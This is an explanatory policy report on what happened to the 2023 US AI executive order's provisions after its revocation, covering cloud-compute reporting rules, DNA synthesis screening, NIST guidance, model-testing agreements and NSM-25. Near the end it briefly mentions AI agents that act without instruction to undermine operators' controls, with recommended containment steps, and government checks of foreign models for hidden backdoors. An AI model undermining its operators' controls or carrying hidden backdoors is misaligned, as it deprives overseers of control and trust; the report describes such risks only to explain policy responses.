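Suppose a French developer signed a contract with an American provider on 6 January 2025 for a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations in a data centre in Virginia. The provider did not have to report the run to BIS or verify the developer's identity, before or after Trump revoked the 2023 order, because the proposed rule had no legal force. BIS could still have questioned the provider through a DPA survey.

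Now suppose that BIS had made the draft final without changes, that all of it was in effect, and that BIS had set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The provider would have had these duties:

| Date | Duty under a final rule |
|---|---|
| Before opening the account | Verify the identity of the developer and its foreign beneficial owners |
| 21 January 2025 | Report the customer and the planned run to BIS |
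| 15 days after any request from BIS | Answer further questions |
| 15 days after discovering an error | Correct the report |

If the developer had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had to report to the provider by 21 January, and the provider would have had until 5 February to pass the report to BIS.

The first report would have been due the day after the revocation. The rule would have outlasted the order, so the provider would have been unwise to ignore the deadline. But if BIS had tried to punish the provider for missing it, the provider could have argued that Commerce no longer held the IEEPA powers needed to enforce that section. A developer resisting a final version of the September reporting rule could not have made this argument.

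With the same chips as before, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the contract would be worth about $139 million, and the provider would face a maximum civil penalty of about $278 million.

The identity checks might not have taken effect by January 2025 even if BIS had finalized the rule quickly. BIS expected to give providers up to a year to set up their programs. If it had issued the final rule on 30 April 2024, the day after comments closed, some providers might have had until the end of April 2025. BIS did not mention a similar delay for the AI reports.

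### The draft and the emergency since January 2025

The proposal is listed on the Unified Agenda as 0694-AJ35. It is uncertain what stage the entry had reached by late 2026, or whether BIS had withdrawn the proposal. If BIS has not withdrawn it, the identity checks and special measures could still become final under the 2021 order. The AI reporting requirement would be much safer legally if the President granted new authority for it. To finalize the rule, BIS would also have to reconsider comments that are more than two years old.

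The emergency behind both orders, which concerns malicious cyber activity, has continued. An emergency declared under IEEPA ends after a year unless the President renews it. Trump has renewed this one twice since returning to office, on 27 March 2025 (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025) and on 24 March 2026 (White House, notice of the same title, 2026). The second renewal runs to 1 April 2027.

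In both notices, Trump listed the orders that had taken further steps to address the emergency. He listed the 2021 order without qualification but marked the 2023 order as revoked. This is good evidence that he still considered the 2021 order valid in March 2026, despite the Chamber's request to rescind it. Because he renewed the emergency, Commerce could still use its IEEPA powers under that order.

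Congress has considered covering foreign cloud customers through export rules instead. Those rules define an export mainly as sending an item or technology out of the country, or releasing technology to a foreign person inside it. A foreign company that merely uses a rented chip in Virginia does neither, as the Japanese website Timewell explains. The Remote Access Security Act would keep that definition and add a separate category for remote access. According to Timewell, the House has passed the bill twice, but it stalled in the Senate both times.

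BIS has since addressed remote access itself in its new export control on advanced chips. An export control can prohibit a transaction or require a licence for it, whereas the AI section of the 2024 proposed rule would have allowed a provider to go ahead with a training run as long as it reported the run.

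## DNA synthesis screening as a condition of federal research funding

Biden addressed synthetic DNA through conditions on federal research funding, rather than a compulsory survey or a draft regulation. Under section 4.4(b) of the 2023 order, funded laboratories were to buy DNA and RNA only from companies that followed a screening framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

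### Why an order on AI covered DNA

Researchers routinely buy DNA and RNA, known together as nucleic acids, by sending a company the sequence they want. Some laboratories make short pieces themselves with benchtop machines.

An AI model might help someone design a dangerous DNA sequence. Someone would still have to synthesise and test it, as Legis1, a website on legislation, points out. Screening orders at the point of sale works whichever model the customer used, and whether or not its developer reported anything to BIS. In its announcement, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House called screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology.

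Seventeen days before Biden signed the order, the Department of Health and Human Services published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), having consulted on a draft in 2022. The guidance was voluntary, and the order tied federal research funding to screening.

### What OSTP asked of sellers

OSTP (2024) published the framework on 29 April 2024. To follow it, a seller should:

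1. State publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that it follows the framework.
2. Screen orders for "sequences of concern".
3. Check that customers who order such sequences, or who buy a benchtop machine, are legitimate.
4. Report suspicious orders to the authorities, including the FBI where appropriate.
5. Keep its screening records for at least three years.
6. Protect its computer systems, its customers' information and any database of dangerous sequences.

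A sequence of concern was one whose closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin the government regulates, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. Sellers were to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. OSTP scheduled stricter practices for 13 October 2026, three years after the health department's guidance. From then on, sellers should check every stretch of 50 nucleotides and watch for short pieces that a customer could join together. They should also try to identify sequences known to cause disease or toxicity, even those from unregulated organisms. Manufacturers should build screening into their benchtop machines by the same date.

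Comparing DNA orders with known pathogens works best against someone copying a known pathogen. It might miss a new design that does the same harm with a different sequence, a weakness that matters in an executive order about AI. OSTP planned to take better detection of such equivalents into account when it updated the framework.

When an order contained a sequence of concern, the seller was to check both the customer and the institution, confirm that the customer had a real affiliation and a legitimate use for the material, and ask whether anyone else would receive it. In September 2024, OSTP clarified that sellers should establish the customer's identity for every order but could skip the fuller check for sequences with no known risk.

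### How the condition binds a laboratory

OSTP left each funding agency to impose the requirement under its own legal powers, such as through the terms of its awards. The clearest surviving example is the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter to the officials who handle its contracts and grants. It contains the exact term they had to put into life-science awards. The term requires recipients to obtain synthetic nucleic acids, and the machines that make them, from companies that "attest to implementing" OSTP's framework. Recipients must also pass this duty on to any partner they pay from the award for work that may involve such purchases.

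The department's term covered more purchases than the framework did. OSTP had described the framework's scope as purchases containing a sequence of concern, but the department's term covered synthetic nucleic acids generally, so a laboratory ordering harmless DNA also had to use an attesting seller. However, the term did not require the laboratory to find out whether the seller's screening worked.

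The funding agency enforces the condition. The National Science Foundation's general grant conditions (NSF, 2026), which are not specific to screening, show the usual remedies. NSF normally notifies a recipient of the problem and gives it a chance to correct it before suspending or terminating an award, but it can act immediately to protect the government's interests. It generally does not pay costs the recipient incurs after suspension or termination. Under the framework, the head of a funding agency could grant exceptions for health or national security reasons after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

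The seller was not a party to the award, so if a company said it screened orders and then stopped, the agency had no grant to take away from it. The main commercial penalty was the loss of federally funded customers. In September 2024, OSTP asked sellers to have a responsible official sign the statement, renew it every January, and promise to tell customers if they stopped following the framework. A seller with no federally funded customers could ignore all of this, but it still had to obey the laws on regulated pathogens and exports.

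Read literally, the OSTP framework asked sellers to take the six steps only when a customer was spending federal life-science money. A seller that followed the framework could arguably have filled private orders without screening them, although running two systems would have been awkward. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the reliance on sellers' own statements and the number of commercial sales that funding conditions miss.

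### The duties in effect on 20 January 2025

Biden gave funding agencies 180 days from the framework's publication, until 26 October 2024, to impose the screening requirement. *Customers* (2024), a guide for laboratories from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, listed that date as the expected start of the requirement at agencies including NSF and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy. But in September, OSTP added a grace period until April 2025 for federally funded researchers and institutions.

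The Department of Energy's letter took effect immediately when it was issued on 22 November 2024, rather than in April. It gave the department's officials 30 days to implement it for sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The letter applied to new funding notices and new agreements, so it did not affect most existing grants. Trump's inauguration was only 59 days later, so few awards may have contained the screening term by then. But any laboratory that had accepted such an award was legally bound by the term on 20 January.

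| Who | Duty on 20 January 2025 | What revocation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a new Energy Department award containing the term | Buy only from attesting sellers | Nothing; the duty was in the award |
| Laboratory whose funding agency was using the grace period | None yet; start planned for 26 April 2025 | The agency could go ahead but no longer had an instruction to |
| Laboratory with no federal money or contract | None | Nothing |
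| Seller of synthetic DNA | None under the framework, unless it had agreed to one | Nothing |

### What agencies did after the revocation

The Energy Department's letter listed the 2023 order among its references, but the term that went into awards mentioned only OSTP's framework. The department had also written that the letter would remain in effect "until superseded or canceled", and revoking the 2023 order did neither. The framework also stayed in place, although it fell within the review that Trump ordered three days after the revocation.

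There is good evidence that the Department of Energy kept the requirement after the revocation. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause H.49* (2024) puts the same duty on the contractor that runs this federal laboratory in New York, and on its subcontractors. The laboratory dates the clause's last revision to 20 February 2025, under a contract modification. It is unclear whether the department added the clause that day or only amended it, but either way the duty was in the contract a month after the revocation. The department's *Financial Assistance Letter* page still listed the screening letter in April 2026.

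The evidence for other agencies is less direct. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considered whether the revocation had rescinded the framework, and cited documents from the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as confirmation that the funding requirement stood. In a version of its guide updated in April 2025, the centre still told buyers that the requirement would begin on 26 April (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Its advice is not binding, but it shows that people who followed the subject closely expected the April date to hold. No funding agency appears to have withdrawn its screening requirement because of the revocation.

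### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the planned start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Most of the order concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. In section 4(b), Trump gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to "revise or replace" the 2024 screening framework.

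Trump kept Biden's basic design. The new framework was to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives Biden had used, and funding agencies were again to ensure that purchases went through sellers that followed it.

Section 7 introduced new penalties. It requires every life-science grant and contract to make compliance with the order "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from people who knowingly submit false claims for payment. A laboratory that breaks the terms could also immediately lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

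In section 5, Trump also asked for a strategy within 180 days for screening outside federally funded work, along with a proposal for legislation where the government lacked the necessary powers. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed the plan to strengthen screening but warned that the order also threatened crucial research.

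Section 4(b) did not cancel the 2024 framework or suspend it while OSTP wrote a new one. Trump told OSTP to "revise or replace" both the framework and a policy on research that could be misused or could create pandemic pathogens. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) treated the order as superseding NIH's rules under the research policy and rescinded them, but it did not mention synthesis screening. Timing may explain the difference. The research policy had been due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, so NIH had to decide at once whether to apply it.

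The instruction to funding agencies in Trump's order refers to the "updated Framework". Until OSTP produces one, no presidential instruction requires or forbids an agency to enforce the 2024 version.

### Where the requirement stands in late 2026

OSTP does not appear to have issued a new framework. In September 2026, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, still had a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* promising an update "once the new framework is available". The page describes the 2024 requirements in the past tense, which suggests that the office no longer considers them in effect. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service could not determine as of July whether OSTP had revised the framework.

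Practice probably differs between agencies. In NSF's grant conditions of 31 July 2026, the condition on synthetic nucleic acids requires recipients to follow NIH's research guidelines but does not mention buying from sellers that attest to screening their orders. The omission is only weak evidence that NSF dropped the requirement, because the document still cites 2014 and 2017 policies on risky research, and NSF can add terms to individual awards.

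The Energy Department's 2024 term still binds laboratories whose awards contain it, unless the department has since cancelled or changed the term. The framework includes stricter practices that took effect on 13 October 2026, so a seller that claims to follow the 2024 text should now be checking stretches of 50 nucleotides, although the President told OSTP to replace the framework more than a year before that date.

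Neither of Trump's orders directly cancelled a funding condition. The revocation removed the instruction to extend the requirement across agencies, but agencies seem to have kept working towards the April date. The May order more likely stalled the requirement, because agencies had little reason to write new award terms around a framework that was about to change. Agencies have not publicly explained their reasons, so this is an inference.

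A statute would settle the matter and could bind sellers directly, including those that serve only private customers. Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey first proposed one in the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. In January 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was promoting a newer bill and reported that five Republicans and five Democrats had signed a letter urging the White House to make screening mandatory. The group had earlier suggested that Congress clarify the government's power over DNA synthesis under existing laws on dangerous pathogens.

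Many of the largest sellers of synthetic nucleic acids already screen and record their orders voluntarily, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories asked Congress to require screening in its current session and suggested that states consider their own requirements. Congress does not appear to have passed a screening bill yet.

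## Model testing agreements, technical guidance and other instructions to agencies

A laboratory that accepted a grant with the DNA screening term had a duty that its funding agency could enforce. The remaining provisions of section 4 put no comparable duty on AI developers. Biden told agencies to write guidance, build tests, assess risks and report to him, and companies took part only if they chose to. Revoking these provisions changed only officials' duties, and often changed little because many officials had already finished their tasks.

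### NIST's guidance for developers

In section 4.1(a) of the 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days (until 26 July 2024) to:

- write a supplement on generative AI to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI
- write a supplement to NIST's guide on secure software development, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models
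- start an initiative on how to measure AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- issue guidelines to help developers red-team their models
- help make testing environments available

NIST published its supplement on generative AI, the generative AI profile, in July 2024. That month it also released draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models, followed by a revised draft in January 2025, shortly before the inauguration. Neither document was legally binding on developers. The misuse guidelines would have been voluntary even in final form, so their draft status hardly mattered, whereas the two BIS proposals were not binding because they were still drafts.

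Biden planned two uses of NIST's guidance that could have given it some legal force. First, once NIST had issued guidance on red-teaming, the test results that developers had to report under section 4.2(a) were to come from tests based on it. Second, he planned in section 4.3 to make safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. The Secretary of Homeland Security had until 27 April 2024 to work NIST's risk framework into those guidelines, and White House staff then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards the mandate.

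If Homeland Security finished its guidelines on the deadline, the 240 days ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office. There is no public sign that any agency had made the guidelines mandatory by then, and revocation ended the instruction to try to do so.

NIST could write AI guidance without the 2023 order because a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, covers its work on AI. Congress enacted that section through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, almost three years before Biden signed the order, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law. Revocation therefore ended the President's instruction but left in place NIST's power and the documents it had already published.

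At the time, a law firm's article in the National Law Review called it unclear how far agencies and companies should halt work they had begun because of the order. *Two Weeks In* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, observed that the review order left the new administration some leeway to keep parts of Biden's policy. NIST does not appear to have withdrawn the generative AI profile or published a final version of the misuse guidelines.

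NIST has also continued to write guidance for frontier developers. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. Recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

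NIST described these practices as progress on the AI Action Plan, which Trump had requested in the review order and the White House published in July 2025. NIST's guidance is still voluntary, as it was in 2024, but it now implements Trump's policy rather than Biden's.

### The AI Safety Institute and the agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute was the part of NIST that tested models with their developers. The Commerce Department set it up after Biden issued the 2023 order, and section 4 of the order did not create it. Revoking the order therefore did not abolish the institute, although it did abolish the White House AI Council.

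On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would work with each company to study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart.

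The agreements needed little legal support, because a company may show its own model to anyone it likes and NIST already had the power to do research on AI. NIST wrote that the evaluations would build on the 2023 order and on voluntary commitments developers had made to the Biden administration. That explained the purpose of the agreements, but the companies took part by consent.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding". If that is right, either company could have withdrawn without legal consequences, though it would have lost the institute's advice and probably some goodwill in Washington. By contrast, a company that wilfully refused to answer the BIS survey risked prosecution. The full texts of the memoranda do not appear to be public, so they may include narrower promises, such as on confidentiality,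 that the parties intended to enforce.

The institute could not demand a model from a company that had not signed, and no reports indicate that either memorandum let it delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

### Testing after the revocation

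In February 2025, within weeks of the revocation, the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* identifies this as a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between the government and a private company. Congress authorised federal laboratories to sign such agreements in the 1980s, so the partnership's legal basis long predated the 2023 order.

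The partnership produced its first benchmark in October 2026, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. A Scale executive said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was dual-use.

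On 3 June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with new priorities. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to evaluate foreign AI systems and check them for hidden backdoors, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

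Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Lutnick's list of tasks supports Carvao on priorities, but MacKenzie was more accurate about what developers would experience, because the government would still ask to test their models and developers could still refuse.

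The centre expanded its testing programme on 5 May 2026, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so both agreements survived the revocation, but on revised terms.

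By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or how many models they covered. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators could assess the models' capabilities. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

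Trump added another voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies were to develop a classified method for deciding which models have powerful enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The government would learn little about a developer that declined, a weakness the 2024 agreements shared.

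Although Anthropic had been working with the institute since 2024, the government still required it to suspend access to a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this requirement with the voluntary review.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order did not change the testing agreements. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, provides that agencies need not alter earlier contracts, grants or presidential actions.

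The centre's position within the government was less secure by November 2026. A White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which appears to summarise the same reporting, adds that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The centre had continued some public work, helping to write the October guidance on incidents.

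The 2023 order would not have prevented any of this, because its section 4 gave the institute no independence. Congress does not appear to have given it any by statute either. The Secretary of Commerce had the power to redirect or reorganise the institute before the revocation, and has the same power over the centre now.

### Finished reports and recurring assessments

Biden also gave agencies tasks that did not involve testing agreements or guidance for developers. The dates below follow from the deadlines in the Federal Register text.

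| Task | Due | What revocation could still end |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure (4.3(a)(i)) | 28 January 2024, then at least yearly | All later assessments |
| Defense hires the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity (4.4(a)(ii)) | 27 February 2024, for the contract | The instruction, but not the contract |
| Treasury reports on AI-related cybersecurity risks for financial institutions (4.3(a)(ii)) | 28 March 2024 | Nothing, once Treasury had published the report |
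| Homeland Security reports on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats (4.4(a)(i)) | 27 April 2024 | Nothing, once the President had the report |
| Commerce reports on models with widely available weights (4.6) | 26 July 2024 | Nothing, once the President had the report |
| Defense and Homeland Security try out AI tools that find software flaws, then report (4.3(b)) | 26 July 2024, for the reports | Nothing, once they had reported |
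| Energy plans and builds tools for evaluating models (4.1(b)) | 26 July 2024, for the plan | The instruction to continue building |

Homeland Security had finished its CBRN report, and Commerce its report on open weights, well before January 2025, so the instructions to write them had no further effect. Revocation could not undo the reports, and Trump did not order anyone to withdraw them. Agencies and Congress could still use the findings.

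Biden's order also requested reports from Homeland Security and Commerce, neither of which created a duty that revocation could end. Homeland Security was to recommend ways of regulating the training, release and use of models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. Commerce was to make regulatory recommendations on models with open weights. In its July 2024 report, Commerce advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict them for the time being. Even if Commerce had recommended a ban, developers could have continued to publish their weights until Congress or an agency acted.

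The infrastructure assessments, by contrast, recurred. The White House announced on 29 January 2024 that agencies had completed the first round. The next was due by about 28 January 2025, but Trump revoked the order eight days earlier, so any agency that had not yet sent its second assessment to Homeland Security no longer had to.

After the 2023 order was revoked, agencies could still choose to assess AI risks in their own sectors, because they regulate or support infrastructure under other laws. Revocation ended the common timetable and the requirement to report to Homeland Security. There is no public record of which agencies, if any, completed a second round of assessments.

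The order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan its AI testing tools and required it to carry out the plan as far as the law and its budget allowed. This duty went beyond a single report but did not recur every year. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. After the revocation, the department could keep any tools it had built and decide for itself whether to improve them.

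The National Academies study depended on a contract with the Defense Department. Revoking the order did not change what the two parties owed each other, so the department could stop the study only by using whatever cancellation rights the contract gave it.

Section 4.3(a)(v) best shows why revocation should be distinguished from other decisions made on the same day. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, with members from companies, universities and government, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gives the Secretary the power to set up advisory committees, so revoking the 2023 order did not by itself dissolve the board. But Gibson Dunn reported that on 20 January 2025, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with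 immediate effect. The firm was discussing another committee, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but Huffman's instruction was general and would have removed the AI board's members too.

### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Section 4.8 of the 2023 order also set a single task, requiring Biden's aides to submit a draft memorandum on AI and national security by 26 July 2024. He signed the memorandum on 24 October as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), and wrote that it "fulfills the directive" in section 4.8. NSM-25 gave agencies a second set of presidential instructions, which would remain in force even if a later President revoked the 2023 order.

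Much of the memorandum concerned the government's own use of AI for military and intelligence purposes. In section 3.3, Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their frontier models for testing, before or after release. The institute would lead unclassified tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. The Energy Department would lead testing for nuclear risks.

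| Who | Testing task in section 3.3 | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
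| AI Safety Institute | Issue guidance on testing and managing dual-use foundation models | 22 April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Report to the President on its findings | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly |

Other agencies that tested models or paid for tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. Developers had no duty to cooperate or follow the advice. Biden made the tests of two models "subject to private sector cooperation", and section 3.3 gave the institute no power to stop a release.

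Trump did not revoke NSM-25 along with the 2023 order. The memorandum is not on the revoking order's list, and it fell under the separate review of Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due by 6 March 2025. None of the dates in the table had passed when Trump took office, so revoking the memorandum with the 2023 order would have cancelled almost all of this work before it was due.

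It is less clear whether the review order of 23 January covered NSM-25. Its section 5(a), as printed in the Federal Register, covers actions "taken pursuant to" the 2023 order. Biden's statement that NSM-25 fulfilled section 4.8 of that order is a good reason to include it. But section 4.8 only told aides to prepare a draft, and Biden could sign the memorandum without any instruction in the order. Either way, the review could not have ended the memorandum, because it left any rescission to agency heads, who cannot rescind a President's instructions.

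NSM-25 therefore remained in force for agencies after January 2025, though some of its cross-references were to a revoked order. This caused little difficulty for the institute, because the guidelines Biden had told it to build on, which NIST issued under section 4.1(a), still existed. CISA's role was less clear, because Biden had described it by reference both to section 4 of the 2023 order and to an April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure.

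Lutnick's June 2025 plan for CAISI overlapped heavily with NSM-25. Like the memorandum, it made the centre the main contact for developers and the lead on voluntary unclassified testing. But it omitted two subjects that Biden had included, the autonomy of AI systems and risks to human and civil rights, and it did not mention NSM-25. When the centre announced its 40 evaluations in May 2026, it credited Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The centre had probably done most of the testing that Biden wanted, but there is no public evidence that it sent the President the yearly reports.

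Trump ended NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked the 2023 order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" (section 3(f)).

The January 2025 revoking order has no equivalent to the last three words of that sentence. They show how a President can write a revocation to remove a set of instructions and the guidance based on it at once, but their absence from the 2025 order doesn't prove what Trump intended.

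The replacement is mainly about the government's own use of AI. Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, and its public text contains no instructions to the centre, no duty to share test results with the centre and no requirement for a yearly report on frontier models. Instead, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard testing methods for national security uses within 120 days. Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies were to form partnerships, which could include joint red-teaming, with "willing" companies.

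A developer that sells to national security agencies faces more pressure under the new memorandum. Trump told those agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, criticised the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

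The centre's testing agreements depended on neither the 2023 order nor NSM-25. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs two months before Biden issued the memorandum, and NIST had announced the renegotiated versions a month before Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The rescission ended the President's standing instruction to the centre to test frontier models, so its role then rested mainly on the Secretary of Commerce's directions and the AI Action Plan.
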